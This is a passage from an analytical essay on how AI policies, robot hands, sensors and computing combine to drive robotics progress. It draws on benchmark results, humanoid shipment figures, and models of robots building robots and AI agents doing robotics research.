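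The table compares their simplest policy with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Both policies received the exact positions of the objects. The predicted rates are for the diffusion policy with the hand and are calculated from the other three rates.

| | Lifting | Pushing | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple policy, gripper | 31% | 27% | 49% |
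| Diffusion policy, gripper | 72% | 63% | 65% |
| Simple policy, hand | 21% | 46% | 15% |
| Prediction if effects add | 62% | 82% | 31% |
| Prediction if odds multiply | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Diffusion policy, hand (measured) | 65% | 68% | 67% |

For lifting, both predictions are about right. For pushing, the measured rate is 14 points below the additive prediction, which suggests that the hand and the better policy partly substitute for each other, though chance could explain that gap. The multiplicative prediction for pushing is 107 percent, which is impossible. For picking and placing, the measured rate is 36 points above the additive prediction, a gap far too large to be chance, because the hand greatly lowered the simple policy's success rate but did not lower the better policy's.

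So the pattern differs from task to task, even with the same two policies and the same two hands. Pick and place supports part of Musk's case, because the complicated hand matched the gripper only when a good enough policy controlled it. But it also shows that a hand with more joints can make a robot worse. If more joints count as a better hand, neither Musk's formula nor the weakest-link rule allows that.

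Other pairs of policies give different results. On pick and place, one policy succeeded 76 percent of the time with the hand and 64 percent with the gripper, while another succeeded 60 percent of the time with the hand and 66 percent with the gripper. Houssaini and colleagues trained each policy separately for each hand, on 50 demonstrations. People may have given better demonstrations with one hand than with the other, which would look like an effect of the hand itself.

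The other tasks show that a factorial test gives useful results only when the task is of medium difficulty. In the stacking task, the simple policy never succeeded with either hand, so improvements can't be expressed as factors. In the reaching task, the additive prediction is 104 percent, which is higher than any possible success rate.

*DexSuite* also has six tasks that a simple gripper can't do because of the shapes involved. The hand is a strict bottleneck on those tasks, since no policy could make up for not having one. But a hand alone isn't enough. With one, the best policies moved a pan in 89 percent of episodes and touched a drill to a point in 50 percent, but no policy toasted bread. *HandsOn* (2026), another simulated benchmark for robot hands, found the same weakness. Eight policies succeeded in only 2 to 3 percent of attempts at using tools and fitting parts together, although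 human operators had completed every task.

*Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that tested each of two control methods on two real hands, the Allegro and the LEAP. The newer control software consistently beat the older on both hands. In one comparison, it succeeded 20 times out of 34, while the older software succeeded twice. The hand also mattered, because the Allegro was better at grasping and pulling, partly because its grip on small, thin objects was stable.

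*DexMachina* (2025) kept the training method fixed and changed only the simulated hand. Larger hands with a motor for every joint learned faster and ended up more successful. Among three hands of similar size, the one with powered fingertips and a folding palm did best on average. This is good evidence that better hardware can raise performance without a better learning method, although the larger hands would probably do badly with small objects such as tweezers.

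### Whether to retrain the policy

A factorial test needs a rule for running the old policy on the new hand. The laboratory can leave the policy unchanged or retrain it, and the two choices can give opposite answers.

*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested policies on other hands without changing them. A policy that had learned to turn a cube with the Allegro hand relied heavily on that hand's unusual sideways joints. It partly worked on the LEAP hand, which can make similar movements, but failed almost completely on the Shadow hand, which has no equivalent joints. The failure doesn't show that the Shadow hand is useless, because the policy had learned movements that suited the Allegro hand.

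*GOTT* (2026) measured how much of the loss such habits can cause. It made three altered versions of a simulated Allegro hand by removing finger links. A policy trained only on the complete Allegro succeeded 17.2 percent of the time on the altered hands. A policy trained on three different hands, including the complete Allegro but none of the altered versions, succeeded 72.1 percent of the time, about as often as policies trained directly on the altered hands (72.2 percent). A researcher who tested only the first policy would have attributed a loss of about 55 points to the missing finger links, when it really came from training.

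*DexFormer 2.0* shows how much variety this kind of training needs. It combined four arms with six hands and kept 6 of the 24 combinations for testing. A policy trained on 6 of the others almost never succeeded on the test combinations. Training on 12 raised the success rate to 6 percent, and training on all 18 raised it to 51 percent. The total amount of practice was the same each time, and even the smallest training set included every arm and every hand. The policy needed training on many pairings before it could treat an arm and a hand as separate parts, a separation that Musk's formula assumes.

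Arms seem easier to exchange than hands. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy that works with object positions relative to the gripper, and receives no joint angles, ran unchanged on five simulated arms with different grippers. It succeeded 71 to 87 percent of the time, averaging 80.2 percent. On the same test, general robot foundation models came close to zero, and methods designed for switching robots reached at most 33 percent. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) found similar success on several real arms when one unchanged policy tried to pick up ten objects, ten times each. The arm with the shortest reach did worst.

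These experiments support the view that AI is the deciding factor, since most of the performance lost by changing the robot's body was recovered once the policy could handle the new body. But they don't show whether a better body helps, because all of the arms could do the job, and a good policy would do no better with the best one.

A fair factorial test would report results for the new hand with both the unchanged policy and a retrained one. The first result shows what happens when a factory swaps the hand without retraining, and the second shows what the new hand makes possible. The laboratory would also need to use the same amount of data, computing and effort for each hand, or the hand with more training would look like the better hardware.

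### Adding touch or a camera

Sensors are easier to test than hands, because researchers can switch them off without changing anything else on the robot. *Learning Touch-Augmented Vision-Language-Action Models from Future Visual Supervision* (2026) added touch to a pretrained robot policy. Removing the part that processes touch cut average success on four tasks, including inserting objects and pressing a stamp, from 71 to 29 percent. The robot still grasped the object every time, so touch helped only with a later stage of the job. That fits Brooks's argument about touch better than it fits a constant multiplier.

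*TacInno* (2026) shows that a sensor can be worthless without the right software. The researchers trained a real robot to wipe a board, insert a plug, lift a can and unscrew a cap, with these average success rates:

| Version of the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Without touch | 51.5% |
| With touch, but without the special training | 47.5% |
| With touch and the special training | 70.5% |

The special training makes the policy learn what touch adds to its other information. Adding the sensor improved results by about 19 points with this training, but did nothing useful without it. A hardware team that tested only the sensor, or a software team that tested only the training, might have given up on its part. The effect also varied by task. Touch raised success at inserting the plug from 14 to 38 percent, but only from 78 to 82 percent at unscrewing the cap.

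Software can also provide most of a sensor's benefit. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used a policy with touch sensing to train a policy that had only cameras. On four simulated tasks, an ordinary camera policy succeeded 61.5 percent of the time, the camera policy trained by the touch policy 77.5 percent, and the touch policy itself 79.5 percent. The training thus provided 16 of the 18 percentage points gained with touch, without requiring a touch sensor on the final robot. On four real tasks, the same training raised success from 50 to 72.5 percent. This counts against a strict weakest-link view, because better training made up for missing hardware. But the developers still needed touch sensors to produce the training data.

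The value of a camera can depend on how good the language model controlling the robot is. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several of Anthropic's models steer a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. They then replaced the forward camera with one that showed the robot from behind. On a scale from 0 to 100, this lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points, but raised the score of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.8 and that of Claude Mythos Preview by 10.7. The effects of changing the camera and using a better model were therefore more than additive.

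Other aids in the same study didn't follow this pattern. A compass improved navigation with every model the researchers tested, while depth images made little difference to most of them. Poor images also affected models differently in the RoboColiseum tests, where noise and blocked lenses lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score nearly four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, 华尔街见闻 reports. Better sensors and better AI can therefore reinforce each other, as Musk's argument requires, but how much depends on the sensor and the model.

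### Robots' Last Exam

The most direct comparison of bodies so far is Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark that opened to the public on 28 November 2026. Its developers rebuilt real workplaces in simulation and turned job descriptions, manuals and videos of people working into complete workflows, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. 新浪科技 reports that nine language models attempted the same 16 workflows with two simulated bodies. One consisted of two free-floating grippers and a camera, with no arms or base to control. The other was the Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms.

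Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the workflows with the floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. None of the nine models completed any workflow with the robot. The models and tasks were the same, so the difference must be due to the change of body, unless it was chance.

Models that could work out how to make a drink failed when they had to do it with joints, a limited reach and a base that takes up space. This seems to support the weakest-link view, but the weak part may be AI rather than the body. Language models are known to be bad at controlling joints, which they didn't have to do with the floating grippers. Berman and colleagues found that no model could get a simulated G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though ready-made controllers can make such robots walk and even dance. The result with the Astribot could have the same cause.

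Before adding each workflow to the benchmark, the developers checked that it had a solution by having a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal data complete every step. 新浪科技 doesn't specify whether that agent used the robot or the floating grippers. If it used the robot, the body is good enough and control is the problem. Having a person teleoperate the simulated Astribot through the 16 workflows would show more convincingly whether the problem is the body or control.

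Chance is also harder to rule out than it may seem, because each model attempted each workflow only once with each body. Five successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 14 and 56 percent, and none in 16 with a rate of up to 19 percent.

The zeros are a bigger problem because they fit every theory. Suppose the drivers multiply and the robot cuts each model's success rate to a tenth. Claude Fable 5.2 would then succeed about 3 percent of the time and have a 60 percent chance of completing none of the 16 workflows. The result would also be zero if the robot subtracted 31 percentage points or more, or blocked the work entirely. The zeros also don't show which model is best with the robot.

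Even a modest handicap can produce such a low rate in a long job. In a ten-step workflow, a drop from 89 to 70 percent success per step would lower the overall rate from 31 to 3 percent. A fairly good body would then look useless only because one mistake ruins the whole drink.

Shorter tasks would avoid much of this problem. Robots' Last Exam already tested the models on 80 separate subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of them but only two whole workflows. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen 4 Max each completed more than a fifth of the subtasks but no whole workflow. In a whole workflow, every step starts from whatever the model left behind, such as loosely packed coffee or a crooked cup. Running each subtask several times with both bodies would probably give enough successes to compare how the models and bodies combine.

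The success with floating grippers also took a lot of time and computation. Claude Fable 5.2 needed about five hours per workflow and read about 54 million tokens. It used 38 percent of its actions for programming and handling files, for instance to make images clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models did no programming on the whole workflows. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they used the available software, as well as how well they understood the work.

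To check the simulator, the developers compared it with a real two-armed robot made by ARX on three jobs: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs and corrected them in simulation. The developers then ran the final programs, unchanged, on both the simulated and the real robot. The real robot succeeded 85.6 percent of the time overall, and its success rates on the three jobs were 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

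That is a good match, so the five completed workflows are less likely to have exploited faulty physics. But the check used short tasks, a different robot and programs the model had already corrected. It doesn't show that a real Astribot would fail at the 16 workflows, or that a real machine could match the results of the floating grippers.

### Algorithms and computing in language models

Researchers have tested combinations of drivers more thoroughly in language models, where an experiment needs only a computer. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much less computing a newer training method needs to reach the same performance. They replaced one component at a time in small models, then all of them together.

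If the separate gains had multiplied, the combined improvements would have made training 21.7 times as efficient as with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9 times. The improvements still contributed to the total, but their effects overlapped, so multiplying them overstated the combined gain almost threefold. A robot developer could make the same mistake by measuring the gains from a better policy, a better hand and a better sensor separately, then multiplying them.

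Algorithms and computing power combined in the opposite way. The largest improvement was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Transformers needed about 8 times less computing than LSTMs to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes more computing. Better algorithms therefore helped developers with bigger computers more, and algorithms and computing power together achieved more than a fixed multiplier would predict.

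If their results extend to the computing budgets of 2023, all of the improvements together were worth about 3,360 times as much computing. At a very small budget, the same improvements might be worth only about 20 times as much. The figure for 2023 is uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and the budgets of 2023 were vastly larger than those tested. The researchers also may not have found the best settings for the older networks. But the improvements probably are worth more at larger budgets, since the researchers also measured this effect within their own experiments.

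*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers how this changes the usual formula, in which capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computing used in training. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability in proportion only while there is enough computing to take advantage of them. After that, even a perfect algorithm adds nothing until computing increases, so the drivers multiply only until computing becomes the bottleneck. The paper also offers another explanation for the results, which is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If computing stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

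Robots may behave similarly. Only Generalist's larger models kept improving with extra data, so the value of that data depended on having a chip that could run a larger model. A factorial test on a small robot computer could show almost no benefit from more data, while the same test on a larger computer could show a substantial one. The laboratory would need to repeat its test at several levels of each driver before treating any result as a general rule.

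The measured rate of improvement also depends on the reference point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all include the same further improvement, which doubles their efficiency. Their advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Similarly, humanoids may improve exponentially compared with a robot from 2020 while their advantage over last year's robot stays the same.

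### The result each view predicts

The three views predict different results when a laboratory upgrades a robot's policy and hand separately and together. In this invented example, the old policy and old hand succeed 10 percent of the time under all three views, and the laboratory retrains the policy for each hand.

| View | New policy only | New hand only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers multiply | 20% | 15% | 30% |
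| The hand is the weakest part | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| AI decides | 40% | 10% | 40% |

If the drivers multiply, the new hand raises the success rate by the same factor with either policy. If the hand is the weakest part and limits success, the new policy adds nothing until the robot has the new hand. If success depends mainly on AI, the new policy helps just as much with the old hand, and the new hand makes little difference with either policy.

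The last row also fits Musk's formula, with a multiplier of 1 for the hand. The view that AI decides is therefore about how large each effect is, not how the effects combine. Musk and Hausman could both be right about the same robot if today's better hands add very little.

A third, even better policy would separate the views more clearly. If the drivers multiply, success with the old hand should rise by another constant factor, at least when measured in odds. Under the weakest-link view, it should not rise if the hand is already the limit. If AI decides, it should keep rising until the robot does about as well as it does under teleoperation. With three policies and three hands, the laboratory could also estimate the elasticity of substitution in the constant-elasticity formula instead of using a number from research on industries.

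Chips would be the easiest driver to add to the test. The laboratory could run each pair with several known delays, and also with a larger model that only the faster chip can run. If chips multiply with the other drivers, a shorter delay should raise the number of tasks completed per hour by the same factor for every policy and hand. If the hand or the motors limit the robot's speed, each further cut in the delay should help less. The results would probably differ between folding a towel and catching a slipping cup, so the laboratory should include both.

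## Whether robots and AI speed up their own improvement

A factorial test can show how the drivers combine at one moment, but not whether they will begin to improve faster. They might if robots build more robots, working robots supply training data, or AI agents take over robotics research. When Musk calls the growth recursive, he means robots building robots, which is probably the weakest of these three feedback loops now.

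### Robots building robots

Suppose a robot takes *H* hours of labour to make, counting the work in its parts, and a fixed human workforce supplies *L* hours a year. People working alone can make *L*/*H* robots a year. If robots do a share *s* of the labour, each new robot needs only (1 − *s*) × *H* hours of human work, so the most the same workforce can make in a year is

*L* / ((1 − *s*) × *H*)

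If robots do a share *s* of the work, output can rise to 1/(1 − *s*) times its earlier level. It can double when robots do half the work and rise tenfold when they do 90 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it again, just as the first 50 percent did. Most of the growth therefore comes only when robots can do almost everything, and the last few jobs are likely to be the hardest to automate.

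This kind of growth also stops when *s* stops rising. A factory where robots do half the work can make twice as many robots a year as before, but its output doesn't keep doubling.

Musk told Patel he wasn't sure how much of the human work in one of Tesla's Gigafactories the third version of Optimus could do, but suggested 10 to 20 percent, maybe more. With the same number of people, that would raise output by 11 to 25 percent. Musk also expects Tesla to hire more people, but growth from hiring isn't a feedback loop.

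The share *s* has to take suppliers' labour into account. If final assembly is a fifth of the labour in a robot and robots do 90 percent of it, *s* is only 18 percent. Output can then rise by 22 percent at most, and only if the workers no longer needed for assembly move to the suppliers. The same limit applies to cost, which Musk expects to fall very quickly once Optimus robots build each other. If assembly labour is a tenth of a robot's cost, eliminating that labour saves only a tenth of the cost. Any further saving in labour has to come from robots working in gear factories, foundries and mines.

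Growth becomes self-sustaining only near full automation, when the size of the human workforce no longer limits it. Even then, the robots have to build new ones faster than the old ones wear out. In an invented example, making a robot takes 2,000 hours of human-speed labour, parts included. A robot that works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, at 40 percent of a person's pace, does the equivalent of 2,400 hours, enough to make 1.2 robots a year. If robots last five years on average, the fleet doubles in about eight months. If they last one year, doubling takes three and a half years, and if they last less than ten months, the fleet shrinks. Pace and durability therefore matter as much to this growth as the range of jobs a robot can do.

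### How fast could such an industry grow?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that very intelligent AI would transform the world quickly only if physical production sped up too. They expect the speedup to begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more and better robot factories, doubling in number about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually, tiny machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks.

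In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set. They think the argument for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One possible reason is that a second factory can make as much as the first, while a second research team may only rediscover what the first found.

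AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* separately estimates a similar speed for robot factories. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how much steel, machinery and electricity an economy needs to expand its own factories. It estimates that with full automation, physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades as now. Both estimates assume that no step needs a person, so they are evidence about how fast growth could be after full automation, not about how soon full automation will come.

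Collison told Musk that labour is only one input, and that land or copper could run short. Musk conceded that growth would not be infinite, but said the economy could still grow by many orders of magnitude because it uses so little of the sun's energy. His reply addresses how large the economy could eventually become, but Collison's objection also applies to how fast it can grow, since a new copper mine usually takes more than a decade to develop.

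Another problem, Patel said, is that Tesla needs huge manufacturing capacity to make a million robots, and the robots are supposed to provide that capacity. Musk replied that a small number of robots could quickly start helping to build more. But by the formula above, a small number can do only a small share of the work, so they would add little to output at first.

How long the growth could last is also uncertain. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* cites an Epoch paper's argument that growth might run for about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 30-fold, before hitting bottlenecks. The figure comes from how much the economy grew between the start of farming and the point where population became a bottleneck. The commenter finds this less convincing than studying particular bottlenecks. That seems right, since robot production could be limited by parts such as harmonic drives, which early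 farming didn't need.

*Toward deep automation*, from nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, accepts that AI and robotics will transform production but rejects the "cartoonish" idea that humanoids will simply replace people in factories. This is a good objection to Musk's version of the loop. Machines that wind motors or cut gears already do so faster than any human or robotic hands. Industry could therefore nearly build itself with few humanoids, in which case better humanoids would not speed it up much.

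Using robots to build robots mainly raises their number and lowers their cost, however fast this loop runs. An Optimus built by robots is no more dexterous than the same model built by people. Capability improves only indirectly, for instance because a company can afford to test more robots, replace worn hands more often or collect more data.

### Production and paid work in late 2026

Humanoid production is growing quickly, though humanoids contribute little to it. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The total for the first three quarters was more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

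The exact numbers are uncertain. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) reports 19,100 robots, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The three research firms still agree that shipments grew roughly four- to fivefold in a year.

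Most of these robots work outside factories. Counterpoint puts entertainment, performances, data production and research at more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half, service and guidance at about 19 percent, manufacturing at 13 percent and logistics at 5 percent. TechNode, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows, a popular use of AgiBot's small X series in China. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places.

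Factory use is growing, though from a low base. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot, another Chinese maker, announced successful tests on production lines at the battery company CATL. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

Shipment counts don't measure how often a person has to step in. A robot in a show can repeat a prepared routine, so its sale is weak evidence of what it can do unaided. In factories, Tesla's and UBTech's robots have so far done only a narrow range of tasks.

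No maker appears to have published the share of robot assembly that robots perform, but it is probably very small. About 2,900 of the 22,000 humanoids, or 13 percent, are for manufacturing of any kind. Even if all of them built humanoids, at UBTech's figure of 30 to 50 percent of human output they could replace only roughly 900 to 1,400 workers on a shift. The fourfold growth in shipments must therefore have come almost entirely from more workers, more factories and ordinary automation, so it is not evidence that robots have begun to build robots.

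Sales create a more ordinary feedback loop, because they can pay for the next model. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue at nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion yuan in all of 2025. By September the company had built a total of 20,000 humanoids. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in nine months, so at least one large maker can fund some of its research from sales.

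Recent forecasts for the whole market have been too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales in China to reach about 28,000 in 2026. In July, TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) forecast that China's shipments would grow 107 percent over the year. Chinese makers had probably passed 28,000 by September, although they exported some of those robots and the firms don't all count the same machines. Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 worldwide, a rise of 210 percent, looks likely to hold, since another quarter like the third would bring the total to about 54,000.

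Tesla's forecasts, by contrast, have been too optimistic. It aimed to make several thousand Optimus robots in 2025, but Fortune cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Sales of robots that perform, guide visitors or serve in laboratories have grown faster than expected, while general-purpose factory robots are behind schedule.

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030. Reaching that from 50,000 in 2026 requires growth of about 79 percent a year, well below the present rate. But Counterpoint expects service and industrial jobs to become the main source of demand within five years, and robots will need to be more capable to do those jobs well. Past sales of robots for entertainment only weakly support that part of the forecast.

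### Data from working robots

Deploying robots can improve their capabilities more directly than using robots to build robots. A working robot records what it senses and does, and its developers use the recordings to train a better policy. With a better policy, robots can do more jobs, so customers buy more of them, and these record more data. This cycle is hard to start because few customers will pay for a robot that fails often, and a robot without customers gathers little data from real work.

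Whether this loop accelerates depends on how many more robots a company can put to work when it has more data. Suppose the number at work is proportional to *D*^β, where *D* is all the data collected so far, and each robot adds data at a fixed rate. If β is 1, ten times as much data puts ten times as many robots to work, and both the data and the number of robots grow exponentially. If β is above 1, their percentage growth rates keep rising. If ten times as much data puts only three times as many robots to work, β is about 0.48, and the total data eventually grow only roughly as the square of time.

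No one seems to have measured β for any fleet, and it probably changes as robots improve. Raising reliability from 80 to 85 percent might win no customers, while raising it from 98 to 99.5 percent might win many. The loop could therefore appear inactive for years and then start suddenly.

At present, developers mostly pay for robot data instead of collecting it from robots doing useful work. Leju Robotics, for example, supplies its Kuavo robots to several data production and training centres. Those robots can improve policies, but their number depends on how much companies will spend on them. Counterpoint also describes unstaffed shops, such as pharmacies, as important places to gather training data, and Galbot has a pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan. This project comes closer to a real feedback loop, as do the warehouse robots whose mistakes Physical Intelligence uses for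 training.

A working fleet could supply a lot of data. Galbot shipped over 1,100 robots in the first half of 2026. If they all worked 20 hours a day, they would record about 8 million hours a year, 16 times the half-million hours used to train Generalist's GEN-1. Many of those hours would show nearly identical movements, though, and data from a year of fetching medicine boxes may do little to teach a robot to fold towels.

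Tesla plans to avoid the starting problem by building robots for training before it has customers for them. With 20,000 robots working 20 hours a day, its Optimus Academy would record 400,000 hours of practice daily and match Generalist's total in 30 hours. Musk told Patel that the real robots would be used to close the gap between simulation and reality. If that works, the number of hours matters less than whether the practice can be used to find the simulator's errors.

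The Academy would still be an investment that can't sustain itself until the trained robots are good enough to sell. Until then, Tesla has to pay for every robot and every broken finger. The plan can get the company past the point where nobody will buy a robot, but only if the data make the robots reliable enough before the money runs out.

### AI agents as robotics researchers

Coding agents can improve robots without waiting for a large fleet. They can write controllers, build simulations, design hardware, and choose the rewards that score a policy's behavior during training. If better agents make research faster, the next improvement comes sooner, but later improvements tend to be harder. Suppose the next doubling of some ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one. If agents have meanwhile made research 1.3 times as fast, the next doubling takes about 15 percent longer than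 the last. If they have made research twice as fast, the next doubling takes 25 percent less time.

Robotics only partly speeds up its own improvement. Most of the acceleration comes from outside the field, from progress in language models, because a better robot doesn't make GPT-6 Astra a better programmer. That progress can still help robotics a lot for as long as it lasts.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-Bench*, tested 11 AI systems on the work of a robot-learning engineer. The benchmark shares its initials with Robots' Last Exam, but most of its tasks require an agent to build software or hardware that will then face a hidden test. The 51 simulated tasks cover four kinds of work, each scored out of 100:

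| | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling robots | 10 | 51 | 67 | 82 |
| Training policies | 45 | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Perception | 8 | 39 | 65 | 82 |
| Mechanical design | 34 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Overall | 24 | 53 | 64 | 73 |

Five of the tasks apply directly to humanoids. In each, the agent had four hours and one graphics processor to train a controller that would make a simulated G1 copy a 20-second recording of a person dancing, fighting, running, sprinting or getting up after a fall. GPT-6 Astra's controllers kept going for 99 percent of the time on average, with joints about 33 millimetres from their targets. Claude Opus 4.8's controllers lasted 51 percent of the time, with joints 70 millimetres off.

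In another group of tasks, an agent practised kitchen jobs, then left its tools and a manual for new agents, which had to do a related job they had never seen. GPT-6 Astra scored 86 on these tasks. One agent's work can therefore make later agents better at controlling a robot, even if the underlying model stays the same.

AI models have barely improved at mechanical design since July. One task was to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms and reach 12 points on a shelf. Most designs were structurally sound, but each was scored with the arm that suited it worst, so all nine models in one comparison got no credit for their margin against tipping over. The scores of 58 for design and 82 for control can't be compared exactly because they aren't on a common scale. But if this pattern continues, AI research will speed up progress on control policies more than on robot bodies,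 and weak hands will hold robots back for longer than weak controllers.

The agents were also much better at improving what they could measure. In some of the policy-training tasks, they could check their progress on the same kind of test that they would face at the end, and their final success rates were within 5 points of their own measurements. In others, the final test added disturbances that the agents had not seen, as often happens in homes and factories. Their final success rates were then 19 points below their own measurements on one set of tasks and 41 points below on another.

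RLE-Bench runs entirely in simulation, and Ma and colleagues give no scores for human engineers, so the results don't show how much faster a laboratory could work with these agents. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, because its coding agents ran experiments on real two-armed robots. People first helped set up each task. They provided a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and assessed the agents' software for resetting the scene and judging the result. The agents then worked on their own, changing the training method, running the policy, studying its failures and trying again.

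The resulting policies reached 99 percent success on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie, but an attempt counted as a success if the robot managed the task within eight retries. Eight independent tries, each with a 44 percent chance of success, would give the same figure, so the result reflects an ability to recover from mistakes as well as precision. All three agents also learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed to do it with the real robot.

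More robots made this research faster, with diminishing returns. Eight robots and eight agents were somewhat more than twice as fast as one of each, cutting the time for the block task from about five hours to two and for the pins from more than 90 minutes to about 40. The robots were idle more of the time because the agents were busy reading each other's work, and the total AI computation needed for a successful policy rose steeply. A large fleet might do better if its robots worked on different tasks, since they would be less likely to repeat each other's experiments.

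Physical experiments limit how much faster agents can make robotics research. By Amdahl's law, if robot movements take up half of a project's time, even an agent that thinks instantly can only double the project's speed. Simulation can replace some experiments, but wear is difficult to simulate. A durability test as long as Honda's could take weeks of nonstop grasping, no matter how quickly an agent designs the next hand.
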